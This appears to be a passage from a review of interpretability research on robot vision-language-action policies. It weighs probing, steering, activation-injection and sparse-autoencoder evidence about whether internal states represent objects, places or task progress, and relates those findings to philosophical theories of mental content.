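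Another way to test whether a network uses a direction is to remove it. *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers* (2026) reports this test on networks that process sequences of brackets. Removing the two, four or eight directions most closely aligned with a probe left performance intact, but removing the same number of random directions caused substantial drops. This is much better evidence of non-use than a single failed injection, because the random removals show that the network was sensitive to damage at that point. *Not All Features Are Created Equal* (2026) applies the removal test to probes that predict a VLA's actions.

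A correlation between how accurately a signal can be read and how often the agent succeeds is weaker evidence that the agent uses the signal. *Beyond Linear Decodability* (2026) examines world-action models, policies that learn to predict how the scene will change as well as how to act. The models tended to succeed more often on instructions whose target a probe could read more accurately, but the paper cautions that this doesn't establish causality. Such caution is needed because, as Ritchie and colleagues explain, a brain region may carry information that correlates with what the brain uses, even if the brain doesn't use that region's copy.

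### Observability and controllability

Buurmeijer, Amo Alonso and colleagues (2026) had much more success with steering in *Observing and Controlling Features in Vision-Language-Action Models*. They borrow their terms from control theory, and they use "feature" for a measurable fact about the robot's behaviour, such as how high it lifts a bowl, rather than for a direction in the activations. A feature is *observable* at a layer if one fixed map recovers its value from the layer's activations for every input. It is *controllable* to a target set if one fixed way of editing the activations brings the robot's behaviour into that set for every input. Neither property implies the other, and they treat both as ideals that real policies meet to some degree.

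Buurmeijer and colleagues used linear maps to recover the gripper's position from four vision-language-action models (VLAs), with an R² between 0.81 and 1.00. Movement commands were harder to recover, especially on data from real robots. The abstract of the conference version describes OpenVLA's action-related quantities as hard to separate linearly, but the longer version reports linearly readable information in every model. Claims that something is not readable therefore deserve some suspicion.

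Their controller looks for the smallest change u to a layer's average activation that brings the probe's reading ξ̂ into an interval from ξ_min to ξ_max. With W as the probe's weights, the solution is

u = (ξ_max − ξ̂) W/‖W‖² if the reading is too high

u = (ξ_min − ξ̂) W/‖W‖² if it is too low

and u = 0 otherwise. This is Bhardwaj and colleagues' formula with an interval as the target. If the arm may lift an object by at most 0.10 m and the reading is 0.16, the edit lowers the reading by 0.06. The controller adds the same u to every token, can act at several layers, and repeats the correction each time the policy computes new actions.

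They tested it on π0.5 in simulation and on a real arm. The table gives the share of runs with the preferred behaviour.

| Preferred behaviour | Unmodified | Best or only prompt | Value vectors | Controller |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grasp a wine bottle at its base (simulated) | 28% | 40% | 3% | 73% |
| Grasp a full coffee mug by its handle | 14% | 46% | 38% | 74% |
| Pick a banana, not a metal fork, for a blender | 52% | 40% | 64% | 100% |
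| Pick a glass bowl, not a plastic one, for an oven | 48% | 62% | 94% | 100% |

The arm still grasped an object successfully in every real-world run, so the edits changed its choice of object without impairing its ability to grasp. This is strong evidence that the directions affect behaviour, but weaker evidence that the policy ordinarily uses them to choose, because an edit can work through a route that the network seldom takes by itself. Keeping the edit as small as possible reduces this worry. A comparison with edits of the same size in random directions would have reduced it further, but the baselines don't include one.

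The result also does not show that the policy represents safety. The researchers fitted the probes to the outcomes of 50 unmodified runs, so the blender direction predicts which object the arm will take. It could be named "banana", "safe" or "reach over there". The unmodified policy took the banana about half the time, so a slight push early on might be enough to change which object it takes, and the images could then guide the arm as it gets closer. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis for Vision-Language-Action Models* (Jeong, Choi and colleagues, 2026) describes the general difficulty that an edit changes the action, which changes the scene, which changes the next activations.

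### What each view makes of the two mismatches

Careful researchers who read content from features require evidence from steering as well as decoding. They should therefore describe π0.5's progress signal as decodable and leave open whether it is a representation. They would say that Huang and Chang's network represents something in its middle layers that they haven't yet found a label for. This is a reasonable research attitude, but it assumes that a label exists. A quantity that helps with counting may not correspond to any property that people have had reason to single out.

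For a teleosemanticist, a failed injection today matters less than what happened in training. A damaged pineal gland still has the function of secreting melatonin, and a signal that later layers no longer use could likewise keep a function it acquired earlier. The question for π0.5 is whether training kept the progress signal because it helped the policy produce the right actions. The higher R² after robot training is consistent with this, but it could also be a side effect of learning to see grippers better. If nothing ever used the signal, it has no content on Millikan's theory, which requires a consumer. Neander's theory might still give it content if training favoured the early layers for responding to the stage of the task. On both theories, a state that is in use can have content even if no one can name that content.

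Bhardwaj and colleagues' monitor is a complicated case for accounts that derive functions from designers and users. Once an engineer connects the probe to a stop button, the signal has a consumer, and it is in error when it halts a run that would have succeeded. On these accounts, the signal gains content even though the policy's weights have not changed. It seems more natural to attribute that content to the robot and monitor together than to the policy alone.

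Interactivists such as Bickhard want the agent to be able to detect its own errors, so the monitor would not satisfy them. *Misrepresentation as a Barrier for Interp (Part I)*, a forum post, expresses the same requirement that a state misrepresent "by its own lights", without an interpreter to judge it. If the progress reading is wrong and nothing in the policy responds, only the engineer is misled. Names don't matter here either. Choe's agent had only numbered states, which mattered for how they guided its gaze. An interactivist would accept that an unnameable state has content if the agent used it to anticipate the results of its actions and responded when those results failed to appear.

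Hutto and Myin would deny content in both cases, since a decodable signal only covaries with something and a used one is only part of a skill. Beer would be more interested in the second case, which resembles what he found in his own agent, where activity clearly affected the outcome but didn't stand for anything in particular. For Dennett and Egan, "task nearly done" is a good description of π0.5's signal for catching failures, but so far it doesn't help explain why the arm moved. Egan can also accept a state that no one can name, because she can describe mathematically what the network computes with it, without any gloss about the world.

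## Whether a state stands for an object or for a place

A signal that a policy clearly uses may stand for a mug or for the place where the mug has always been. To tell which, researchers need cases in which the mug is not in its usual place. They can move the mug, swap it with another object, or insert activations from one scene into the policy while it processes another.

An arm has to move to a position, so even a policy that tracks mugs perfectly must at some stage translate its representation of the mug into coordinates or movements. This complicates all of these tests, because finding coordinates inside a policy doesn't show that it has failed to represent the object. The relevant evidence is whether the coordinates change when the mug moves.

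### The coin at the end of the level

The best-known case of this kind comes from CoinRun, a video game in which an agent starts at the left of a level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to a coin. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), Langosco and colleagues trained agents on levels in which the coin was always at the far right, next to a wall. When they put the coin in random places, the agents often ran past it to the end of the level. Training had rewarded the agents for getting the coin, but they could get the same reward by moving right.

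It is less clear how completely the agents ignored the coin. An agent that only runs right will still touch some coins that lie in its way. Langosco and colleagues estimated how many by counting how often their agents would have hit an invisible coin. The agents missed real coins less often than this baseline implied, so they responded to the coin a little. *CoinRun* (2023) found even less of a response. Its agent got the coin in 59.13 per cent of test levels, while a program that chose at random among three rightward moves got it in 55.50 per cent. The trained agent might have done better only because it was better at avoiding lava and monsters.

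Surprisingly little variety in the coins' placement fixed the problem. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) repeated the experiment and found that agents learned to go for coins anywhere in a level if the training levels spread them over the rightmost fifth. *Reinforcement Learning from LLM Feedback to Counteract Goal Misgeneralization* (2024) states that, in general, such failures occur when the training environments are too alike or when something that matches the goal during training stops matching it afterwards.

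The correct label for a state may be closer to an order, such as "move right" or "close the gripper now", than to the name of an object or a place. A test that only compares "mug" with "that spot" would leave out such a label.

### Moving the groceries

The LIBERO benchmark uses test scenes that are nearly the same as its training scenes. *LIBERO-PRO* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2025) changed the test scenes. In one task, a robot arm has to put a bottle of salad dressing in a basket. When the researchers replaced the bottle with alphabet soup, the arm picked up the soup. When they removed the bottle without replacing it, the arm closed its gripper on air where the bottle usually stood. With objects in new positions, the models OpenVLA and π0 never succeeded, and π0.5 succeeded in at most 38 per cent of runs on any of the four sets of tasks.

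In *LIBERO-Plus*, Fei, Wang and colleagues (2025) found smaller losses with a different set of changes. Changing the layout, either by adding irrelevant objects or by moving the target, lowered π0's success from 94.2 to 70.4 per cent and OpenVLA's from 76.5 to 31.6. For π0 and four other policies, the added objects made little difference, but moving the target lowered success considerably. Fei and colleagues conclude that the policies rely on memorised positions and don't really understand what the objects are.

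That conclusion goes too far for the stronger policies. In *RageVLA*, Singh and Kanjilal (2026) measured how success falls as the target moves further from its usual place. They compared π0.5, trained on LIBERO's original demonstrations, with their own company's policy, RageVLA, trained on data in which objects were almost never in their original LIBERO positions. Each figure comes from 200 simulated runs, with the object moved along one axis of the table.

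| Distance moved | π0.5 | RageVLA |
|---|---|---|
| 0 cm | 100% | 96.5% |
| 7 cm | 91.0% | 98.0% |
| 14 cm | 59.5% | 88.0% |
| 21 cm | 39.5% | 90.5% |
| 28 cm | 10.5% | 86.5% |

π0.5 succeeded more often than not with groceries that had moved 14 cm, although a gripper that always closed at the old spot would have missed most of them. It must therefore have used the object's actual position to some extent. But its performance got much worse with distance, which wouldn't happen if the policy fully tracked the object, at least within the arm's reach.

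The policy may go for whatever object is nearest the usual spot, and that label may fit these results better than "salad dressing" or "that spot". Such a policy would find the bottle after a small move, miss it after a large one, and pick up any soup that had taken the bottle's place. It would also often fail when two objects swapped places, and π0.5 succeeded in only 19.5 per cent of such runs. To test this explanation, researchers could move the bottle 7 cm and put the soup exactly where the bottle had been.

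A policy may also know where an object is and still reach for it badly. Baker and colleagues would call this misuse of a good representation. *Decoupling the Declarative from the Procedural in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) reports that its own policy's success rate fell by 21.3 points when the layout changed, and attributes the drop to the action expert, which adapted poorly to unfamiliar positions. Most policies express movements in a fixed frame, so the same grasp requires different numbers at each position. The policy in *Beyond World-Frame Action Heads* (2026) instead uses a local frame computed from what it observes, and it succeeded in 82.1 per cent of runs with changed layouts. This fits the idea that part of the trouble lies in producing the movement. Changed layouts remain a problem, though. A model described in *ΔWAM* (2026) succeeded in 98.2 per cent of runs in the original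 scenes and 58.4 per cent with changed layouts.

Success rates alone can't distinguish these explanations. Recording where the gripper goes when it fails would help, because a near miss at the bottle's new position suggests imprecise control, while a smooth grasp at the old one suggests that the policy had the wrong target. Zhou and colleagues describe the gripper heading for the old position, but they illustrate this with individual runs.

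### Replacing activations during a run

Bryce Grant, Xijia Zhao and Peng Wang looked for the cause of such failures inside the policies. In the current version of *Not All Features Are Created Equal*, they record a policy's activations H while it performs task A. They then start the policy on task B, with B's objects in view, and overwrite some of its activations at every step t with the recorded ones:

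Hₜᴮ ← Hₜᴬ

One experiment on π0.5 overwrites activations in the last two of the action expert's 18 layers with activations from task A. The premise is that if the injected activations contain a concept of a task, the policy should apply that concept to the current scene. If they contain coordinates, the arm should repeat its path from task A.

To measure which run the arm follows, they compare its action aₜ with the actions in the original runs of A and B:

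Δₜ = cos(aₜ, aₜᴬ) − cos(aₜ, aₜᴮ)

Here cos is cosine similarity. The override rate is the share of steps that resemble A more than B, leaving out near-ties:

override rate = P(Δₜ > 0.05, given that |Δₜ| > 0.05)

For example, if the cosines are 0.8 with A and 0.3 with B, the step counts as following A. If they are 0.52 and 0.50, the step doesn't count.

| Policy | Override rate | With ties included | Success at task B |
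|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | 99.6% | 99.6% | 2.6% |
| X-VLA | 99.8% | 52.8% | 0.0% |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 96.4% | 77.9% | 5.0% |
| GR00T N1.5 | 57.0% | 6.7% | 0.0% |
| SmolVLA | 52.1% | 52.1% | 0.0% |

(OpenVLA-OFT is a version of OpenVLA that outputs continuous movements. The other three new names are also VLAs, and SmolVLA is by far the smallest of the five.)

The result for π0.5 is very clear. The figures with ties included for X-VLA and GR00T need more care because they use a different measure, the direction in which the gripper moves. Few of GR00T's steps were ties, so its drop from 57.0 to 6.7 per cent is mostly due to the change of measure. X-VLA had many ties, and on the original measure its rate with ties included is only 39.5 per cent.

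An override rate near 50 per cent is also close to chance, because an arm that follows neither run will resemble each of them about half the time. Grant and colleagues confirmed this with π0.5 by injecting random activations of the same size as the recorded ones. Over 200 runs the override rate was 45.5 per cent, and the arm did not perform task A. This control shows that the effect of the recorded activations in π0.5 depends on their content. It also means that the overall rates for SmolVLA and GR00T are not much better than chance, although the rates vary widely within each model. SmolVLA's rate was 78.6 per cent for injections into its action expert and 25.6 per cent for injections into its vision-language model. GR00T's ranged from 33.3 to 85.6 per cent across sets of tasks.

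The researchers also compared the shapes of whole paths, a stricter test than comparing directions step by step. For π0.5, the injected path was closer to A's in 90.7 per cent of runs on one set of tasks and 86.4 per cent on another. On long tasks it was closer in only 45.8 per cent of runs, a drop they attribute to runs of unequal length.

### The same test on a real arm

Grant and colleagues then trained π0.5 further on seven tabletop tasks for a UR10e, an industrial robot arm. One task was to put a plush toy in a bowl, and another was to stack a grey block on a blue one. When the instruction asked for the toy task but they injected activations from the block task, the arm stacked the blocks in 26 of 26 runs. When they did the reverse, the arm put the toy in the bowl in 18 of 26 runs. In the other eight, it first reached for the toy but went wrong after the gripper failed to hold it. The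 arm did the wrong task in none of 49 runs without injection and in one of 48 runs with random activations.

They next moved the object 10 to 15 cm from its position during the recording and injected the recorded activations again. In all 50 runs the arm went to the old position, where it closed on empty air or, if another block was there, picked up that block. When two blocks had changed places, it stacked them smoothly in the wrong order. When given the instruction for the same task without injection, the policy reached for the object in its new position.

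Grant and colleagues conclude that the policy contains "coordinate-bound motor programs", and that these explain why small displacements break policies in the benchmarks.

The experiment doesn't support the second half of that conclusion, because of how π0.5 produces an action. Like π0.7, it starts from random noise, here called ε, and adds a correction v. In the recorded run, aᴬ = εᴬ + vᴬ. Overwriting the last two layers fixes the correction at vᴬ, whatever the cameras show, so the new action is

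a = εᴮ + vᴬ = aᴬ + (εᴮ − εᴬ)

If the noise is the same in both runs, the difference in brackets is zero and the policy outputs exactly the recorded action. Suppose one number in the command started as noise of 0.4 and ended as 1.0, a correction of 0.6. Adding the same correction to 0.4 gives 1.0 again, even if the mug is now on the other side of the table. Grant and colleagues confirmed in simulation that the match is exact, and reused the recorded noise in their injections on the real arm.

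The injected run on the real arm was essentially a playback of recorded commands, because the injected layers prevented the object's new position from affecting the movement. Even a policy that tracked the object perfectly would have failed the test in the same way. Similarly, replaying a careful driver's recorded steering on a different road would make the car leave the road, but this wouldn't show that the driver had memorised the first one.

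The same problem affects another of their results. They trained versions of π0.5 on 168, 512 and 1,693 demonstrations to see whether more data would weaken the override. The arm followed the injected task in all 54 runs with each version. This is what one would expect from replaying late activations, however well each version tracked objects.

They also blended recorded and live activations. When the recording made up a quarter of the blend, 4 of 35 runs followed task A, and when it made up half, 34 did. The cameras still influenced the movement in the half-and-half runs, so these weren't pure playback. But the live activations were produced under the instruction for task B, so there was no reason to expect them to correct a grasp at A's object.

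The comparison without injection is more informative about what π0.5 tracks. There, the arm reached for an object that had moved 10 to 15 cm, which is consistent with π0.5's fairly good results at similar distances in simulation. The benchmark failures at larger distances must come from something earlier in the policy, where the cameras can still affect the choice of target.

The injections show that the last layers of π0.5's action expert contain nearly everything needed to specify a movement, but it is uncertain whether they specify absolute positions. In simulation, π0.5 outputs changes in position, so repeating the same commands from the same starting pose will lead to the same place. If the arm started 10 cm further left, a state that stood for a place would still bring it to that place, but a list of movements would bring it 10 cm to the left of there. Grant and colleagues acknowledge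 a related possibility, that the coordinates might be relative to the scene. They suggest testing this by shifting the whole simulated world, but they haven't done so.

### Editing earlier in the network

A test of whether a state stands for an object or for its place has to change the state early enough for the policy to combine it with the current observation. An older paper, *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (2023), comes close to such a test with a network that steers a mouse through a maze to a piece of cheese. The researchers identified 11 channels, or groups of activations, that track the cheese, and edited them to indicate a different square. The mouse then tended to head for that square.

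They scored each edit by how probable it made the path to the chosen square, averaged over all the squares of 13-by-13 mazes. Editing a single channel gave a score of 0.647, and editing all 11 gave 0.695. Moving the real cheese worked better than either, so the network must have had other ways of tracking the cheese that they hadn't found.

The edit, unlike a playback, still let the rest of the network compute a route through the current maze. The channels also tracked the cheese when it moved. "The cheese is here" is a reasonable label for such a state, and it refers to both an object and a place.

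Grant and colleagues made a comparable edit to the vision-language model that feeds π0.5's action expert. They replaced the instruction with meaningless filler of the same length and, at an early layer, added one direction computed from runs with the real instruction. The arm completed the intended task in 113 of 150 runs. It did so in 6 with a random direction of the same size and in 2 with the direction for another task. Similar edits worked in three of the other four policies, but not in OpenVLA-OFT.

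Here the action expert still had to compute the movement from the current scene, so the direction could stand for a goal such as "the wine bottle" while the expert's last layers specify movements. Some evidence from probes supports this. In π0.5, the identity of the task was easier to read from the vision-language model (76.4 per cent at its best layer) than from the action expert (66.4 per cent at its best layer). In SmolVLA, the state of the robot and the scene was much easier to read from the action expert than from the vision-language model.

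If content differs by layer like this, there is no single answer to whether π0.5 represents the mug or the spot. But the researchers applied the goal direction in the same scenes they had computed it from, so it might also mean "the thing that usually stands over there". They could test this by moving the object and then adding the direction. If the arm went to the object's new position, that would be good evidence that the direction is about the object.

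RageVLA makes such a test easier because a separate part of the system gives the policy an explicit list of objects and their positions. When Singh and Kanjilal shuffled the positions on the list but left the camera images unchanged, the success rate fell from 96.5 to 21.5 per cent. Removing the list made no difference in these familiar layouts, so the false positions must have caused the fall, not the loss of information. The shuffled list can naturally be described as misrepresenting where an object, such as the salad dressing, is. But the designers built the object labels into the list, so we can't conclude from it that a network would form such a state by itself.

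### Names that don't guide the arm

An instruction that names an object doesn't settle whether the policy's state stands for that object or for a place. A state that a probe reads as "soup" may show only that the word "soup" was in the prompt. In all five policies, Grant and colleagues could tell from the late layers what kind of instruction the policy had received, with over 99 per cent accuracy, yet the instruction often made little difference to what the arm did. OpenVLA-OFT succeeded in 96 per cent of runs with an empty instruction on tasks where the scene made clear what to do. When the instruction was "do not" followed by the task, π0.5 did the task anyway in 29 of 30 runs. Changing the name of the object made no significant difference to where π0.5's gripper ended up.

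Policies do use the instruction when one scene allows several tasks. On a set of ten such tasks, an empty instruction reduced π0.5's success from 92.6 to 5.8 per cent and OpenVLA-OFT's from 98 to 12 per cent. That 12 per cent is about what a policy would get by picking one of the ten tasks at random. Fei and colleagues report that blank instructions greatly reduced OpenVLA-OFT's success only on long tasks, and it isn't obvious why the two results differ. When they asked for a different object in the same scene, success fell almost to zero, and the arm usually reached for the original object.

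Some reports that policies ignore instructions may be due to the testing software. LIBERO-PRO includes tests with a new goal, and π0.5's published score on them is close to zero. Singh and Kanjilal point out that the usual software takes the instruction from a file name that still contains the old wording. π0.5 may therefore have been scored on the new task after being given the old instruction. They cite an independent rerun, posted in an online discussion, in which π0.5's success rate rose from 4 to 26 per cent once it received the new instruction, though it still failed on most of these tasks.

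### Object or place on each view

Theories of content specify what a state would have to do to be about the mug. They differ on which grasps are mistakes, much as they differ on whether a frog makes a mistake when it snaps at a pellet. They don't predict where an arm will go, since that depends on the network.

| View | What a state about the mug should do | What follows from the experiments |
|---|---|---|
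| Content read from features | Follow the mug to new places, and redirect the arm when edited | π0.5's last layers specify movements. Its earlier layers may track the object, or whatever is near the usual spot |
| Millikan | Guide grasps that succeeded in training because a mug was there, even if it doesn't follow the mug now | A grasp at the empty spot can be an error about the mug |
| Neander | Respond to mugs, because training favoured that response | If the state responds to anything near the usual spot, that is its content, and picking up the soup is no error |
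| Functions from designers and users | Help the robot do what people want with the mug | Reaching for the old spot is an error because the owner wanted the mug |
| Bickhard | Set up an expectation, such as resistance at the fingers, whose failure the robot can detect | Closing on air is an error for the robot only if it registers the miss, which the replays gave it no chance to act on |
| Varela and colleagues | Matter to something that has to keep itself going | Neither the mug nor the spot means anything to the arm |
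| Hutto and Myin | Nothing, because a grasping skill has no content | The skill suits some layouts and not others, and no state is false |
| Dennett and Egan | Make "mug" a more useful description than "that spot" | For π0.5, "mug" is useful after small moves and much less so after large ones |

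## How training data and later training change what features respond to

RageVLA and the later CoinRun agents coped well with moved objects after training on scenes where objects were in unusual or varied places. Different training can clearly change behaviour, but it may not change what the internal states respond to, because two policies could have the same features and connect them to movements differently. To find out whether the features change, researchers have to compare them across networks trained differently.

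*Sparse Autoencoders Reveal Interpretable and Steerable Features in VLA Models* (Swann, McGranahan and colleagues, 2026) compares two versions of π0.5 and one of OpenVLA. One π0.5 was fine-tuned on LIBERO, whose 40 simulated tasks share about 20 scenes. The other was fine-tuned on DROID, about 75,000 recordings of real robot arms in varied surroundings. The researchers trained sparse autoencoders (SAEs) on the activations these policies produced for 1,693 LIBERO recordings and for 2,000 DROID recordings with 1,545 different instructions. They averaged each layer's activations over all image and text tokens, so every feature has one value fₜ at each time step t.

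### Measuring how general a feature is

Swann and colleagues describe each feature by four numbers. With E for the set of all recordings and E⁺ for those in which the feature is ever active, they are

coverage: c = |E⁺| / |E|

onset count: o = mean of Σₜ max(0, sₜ − sₜ₋₁)

relative run length: ℓ = mean of (steps switched on) / (onsets × length of the recording)

magnitude: a = mean of the highest fₜ

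The means are over the recordings in E⁺. The state sₜ changes to 1 when fₜ rises above 0.1 and returns to 0 only when fₜ reaches 0, so small fluctuations in fₜ don't count as new onsets.

A feature for grasping should be active in most recordings, in short bursts, at least once for each object. A feature that responds to one particular demonstration should be active in few recordings and stay on for much of their length. For each dataset, the researchers labelled 15 features as general and 15 as memorised after looking at when they were active, then fitted a formula that turns the four numbers into a probability:

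LIBERO: P(general) = σ(−4.20 + 1.89o + 1.80c + 0.52a − 0.36ℓ)

DROID: P(general) = σ(−1.78 + 0.74o + 2.36c + 0.35a − 1.04ℓ)

Feature 1939, from layer 5 of the LIBERO policy's backbone, shows how the formula works. It is active in 73.2 per cent of recordings, always within the first 20 steps and regardless of the task, so it probably responds to the arm's starting pose. Its onset count is 1.00, its magnitude 0.037 and its run length 0.127, which gives

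−4.20 + 1.89 + 1.32 + 0.02 − 0.05 = −1.02

and σ(−1.02) is 0.27. The feature therefore counts as memorised, although it occurs in nearly three quarters of the recordings. (The published numbers don't fit together perfectly, because a feature whose highest activation averages 0.037 could not regularly pass a threshold of 0.1. One of them is probably on a different scale.)

Swann and colleagues describe this as a mistake by their classifier, and the feature's score was not close to the cutoff for being general. If the feature had been active in every LIBERO recording, it would still have scored only 0.37. If it had switched on twice per recording instead of once, it would have scored 0.70. Applying the DROID formula to the original four numbers gives 0.64, so the same pattern of activity would count as general there.

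DROID feature 1381 has the opposite profile. It is active when the robot handles a metal, glass, plastic or paper lid, and it occurs in 116 of the 135 recordings whose instructions mention a lid. But lids are rare in DROID, and the feature stays on for 99 per cent of a recording, so it scores about 0.18. Swann and colleagues associate it with grasping a lid. Since it is on almost throughout, "lid in view" or "lid task" might be a better name, and either would be a general concept. In this classification, "memorised" often means something closer to "narrow" or "not repeated within a run".

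### More varied data, more general features

| Policy | Features | General | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA, five layers | 9,389 | 42 | 0.4% |
| π0.5 trained on LIBERO, four backbone layers | 7,175 | 188 | 2.6% |
| π0.5 trained on DROID, four backbone layers | 6,649 | 719 | 10.8% |

Swann and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning on small datasets increases memorisation, while larger, more varied datasets favour general features. This is plausible and consistent with policies reaching for where an object used to be, but the numbers in the table support it less firmly than they seem to.

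The two π0.5 rows use different formulas, and the one for DROID is more lenient towards a feature that switches on once per recording. Fitting them separately makes sense because wide coverage is more impressive when the scenes vary more, but some of the difference between 2.6 and 10.8 per cent may come from the change of formula. The researchers also left ambiguous features out of the labelled set and consulted the same measures when they assigned the labels. The formulas' near-perfect accuracy on labelled features is therefore weak evidence of how well they classify the many ambiguous ones.

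DROID is more varied than LIBERO, but its recordings also come from real robots, are longer and far more numerous, and specify movements as joint positions instead of hand movements. A cleaner test of variety would train one policy on a thousand recordings from five kitchens and another on a thousand recordings from five hundred kitchens.

For OpenVLA's row, the paper describes a model fine-tuned on LIBERO's spatial tasks but analysed on recordings from the goal tasks. If that is right, a feature that responds to only one of those recordings can't reflect memorisation of it during fine-tuning. An SAE learns to reconstruct whatever activations it is trained on, so it may dedicate a direction to an unusual scene even if that scene was absent from the policy's training. Researchers could check this by running the same analysis on recordings kept out of the policy's training. If such narrow features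 were just as common there, they would reflect differences between the scenes more than the policy's memory of them.

Other work confirms that the proportions depend heavily on the procedure. Mai, Zhu and Do (2026), in *Beyond Task Success*, used the same four measures and three more, with their own hand labels. On LIBERO, they classed 64.1 per cent of the features in π0.5's representation of the current view as memorised, compared with 97.4 per cent for the backbone layers in Swann and colleagues' study. They also tested three policies on RoboTwin 2.0, a benchmark with 50 two-armed tasks. All three had a higher share of memorised features for the current view on RoboTwin 2.0 than on LIBERO, so a benchmark with more tasks doesn't always yield a higher share of general features.

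### Steering the general features

Individual features give better evidence that some of what these policies learn applies across tasks. One feature in the LIBERO policy activates each time the gripper picks up or puts down an object, so it activates twice in a task with one object and four times in a task with two. A DROID feature activated 16 times while a robot moved eight bottles. Other features fall between general and memorised, such as one that responds most strongly to chess pieces in a particular office and more weakly to chess boards elsewhere.

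Swann and colleagues steered the LIBERO policy with two of its general features. From the tenth step of each run to the end, they added a multiple of the feature's direction to every token of layer 5. Feature 128 is normally active when the gripper is above an object and about to grasp it. In all three tasks they tried, adding it made the arm go to the object and hover there without picking it up. Feature 1902 is normally active while the arm carries something to its destination. Adding it made the arm skip the grasp and go straight to the destination, and in one task the arm pushed the basket out of the way.

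These runs are few, and the researchers don't report the same test with random directions. But random interference would be unlikely to make an arm hover above a bowl, a moka pot and a can of soup. The effects also match what normally happens when each feature is active, so "gripper above the target" is a well-supported name for feature 128. Many other features with equally clear patterns of activity had little or no predictable effect when steered. Steering with memorised features sometimes pushed the arm in a fixed direction and sometimes seemed to make it replay a demonstration.

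Steering the output of the backbone's last layer had no effect, even with strong edits, probably because the action expert uses values computed inside each backbone layer and no component that produces movement uses the last layer's output. The proportions in the table still include that layer's features, although those features cannot influence the arm.

### Protecting what the backbone has already learned

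A VLA's backbone has features for mugs and bowls before it controls a robot. Fine-tuning can damage them, because errors in the movements send gradients from the action expert back into the backbone and change its weights. Driess and colleagues proposed knowledge insulation in 2025 to prevent this. In outline,

h = backbone(o)

a = expert(stop(h))

where o is what the robot senses and a the movement. The stop operation passes h on unchanged, but the calculation of gradients treats its output as a constant. The expert's errors then change the expert's weights and leave the backbone's alone.

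Without insulation, an untrained expert can push the backbone's features in a direction that depends on the expert's random starting weights. For example, suppose the backbone has a single weight v = 2 and the input is 1, so its feature is h = 2. The expert multiplies h by its own weight w, and the correct output is 3. If w starts at 0.5, the output is 1 and the gradient of the squared error with respect to v is 2 × (1 − 3) × 0.5 = −2, so training raises v. If w starts at −0.5, the output is −1 and the gradient is 2 × (−1 − 3) × (−0.5) = 4, so training lowers v. Insulation blocks this gradient from reaching the backbone, so v stays at 2 and only w changes.

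π0.5's backbone can still learn about movement, because engineers also train it to output actions as tokens, and the gradients from that task reach it.

On theories that derive content from selection, a feature's content can depend on which gradients reach it. Under insulation, training never favours a backbone feature for helping the expert move the arm. Millikan's theory requires a producer and a consumer that selection has fitted to work together, but here only the expert adapts to the other. She might therefore trace a backbone feature's content to its role in producing tokens, or to the expert's adaptation to it. On her theory, features in two policies could respond to exactly the same things and still be about different things.

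The evidence that insulation preserves general features is weak. Swann and colleagues compared versions of π0.5 at several stages of fine-tuning on DROID. As ordinary fine-tuning went on, features tended to cover fewer recordings and stay active for longer, while the insulated version showed the reverse. The median probability that a feature was general was 0.190 after 10,000 steps of ordinary fine-tuning, 0.181 after 30,000, 0.179 after 60,000 and 0.181 after 90,000, compared with 0.206 for the insulated version. The researchers call the shifts subtle. They tested only one insulated model and don't report how much the median varies between SAEs trained from different random starts. Insulation also can't be enough to prevent narrow features, since both versions of π0.5 in the table above had it.

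Kachaev and colleagues (2025) let the gradients through but penalise the policy if its visual features drift. In general form, a penalty of this kind changes the training loss to

L = L_action + λ D(h, h*)

where h is the policy's representation of an image, h* is the representation of the same image in a frozen teacher network, D measures the mismatch and λ sets how much it counts. Suppose the robot's recordings never require it to tell a mug from a bowl. The action loss alone would let the two representations merge, but if the teacher separates them, merging them incurs a penalty. According to Swann and colleagues' summary, policies trained this way generalised better to tasks that require spatial reasoning. The same summary describes a design by Grover and colleagues with two vision encoders, one frozen and one free to adapt, which coped better with visual changes and new instructions.

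These results concern behaviour, and better generalisation is only indirect evidence about what a feature responds to. A penalty that keeps a policy close to a teacher also preserves the teacher's blind spots. If the teacher was trained on web images and never distinguished a full mug from an empty one, the penalty does not help the robot learn to do so.

### Whether features come to anticipate what happens next

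Training might also add information about how a scene will change. Molinari, Nevali and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent World Representations in OpenVLA*, looked for such information in OpenVLA, whose training only required it to imitate recorded actions. They averaged the vectors that represent an image at step t into a single embedding eₜ, and trained probes to predict the change over the next K steps from the network's activations at step t:

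Δe = eₜ₊ₖ − eₜ

Predicting the change is a better test than predicting the later embedding, which a probe could do well just by repeating the present one. On the four sets of LIBERO tasks, the best probes reached an R² between 0.09 and 0.18 for K = 1 and between 0.52 and 0.67 for K = 30. Probes that used only the present embedding always did worse, so the network's processing had made information about the coming change easier to read.

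The advantage was less consistent for an early checkpoint of OpenVLA, where the plain embeddings sometimes did better. It was smaller for versions fine-tuned on LIBERO than for the original. Molinari and colleagues take these results as a hint that broad training builds up knowledge of state transitions and that narrow fine-tuning adds less. The evidence is only suggestive because the embeddings also come from the checkpoint being tested. If they differ between versions, the probes had a different target for each version, and a lower R² could mean that the target was harder to predict.

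Their term for this knowledge, "world model", is also too strong. The recordings show a robot acting competently. After the gripper closes on a bowl, the bowl usually goes up, and a probe can learn this without any information about what would happen if the gripper opened instead. The probes therefore test knowledge of what Buhrmann and colleagues call the agent's sensorimotor habitat. A model for choosing between actions must also cover the actions the agent doesn't take.

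Mai and colleagues approached the question by comparing VLAs with world-action models, which also learn to predict the future scene. They sorted SAE features into three kinds. Memorised features occur only in particular recordings or scenes. Reactive features respond to what is happening now, such as a grasp, across many recordings. Predictive features provide evidence about what comes later. Their most distinctive measure compares a feature's direction d with the network's state y at later steps:

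future consistency = average of cos(d, yₜ₊δ), weighted by the feature's activation

The table gives the share of active features that they classed as predictive on LIBERO.

| Policy | How it uses prediction | Features for the current view | Features for the future |
|---|---|---|---|
| LingBot-VA | Imagines the future, then acts | 17.0% | 53.2% |
| VLA-JEPA | Only during training | 13.2% | 16.9% |
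| FastWAM | Only during training | 4.0% | 7.3% |
| Cosmos Policy | Predicts future and action together | 2.7% | 5.9% |
| π0.5 | None | 1.2% | – |

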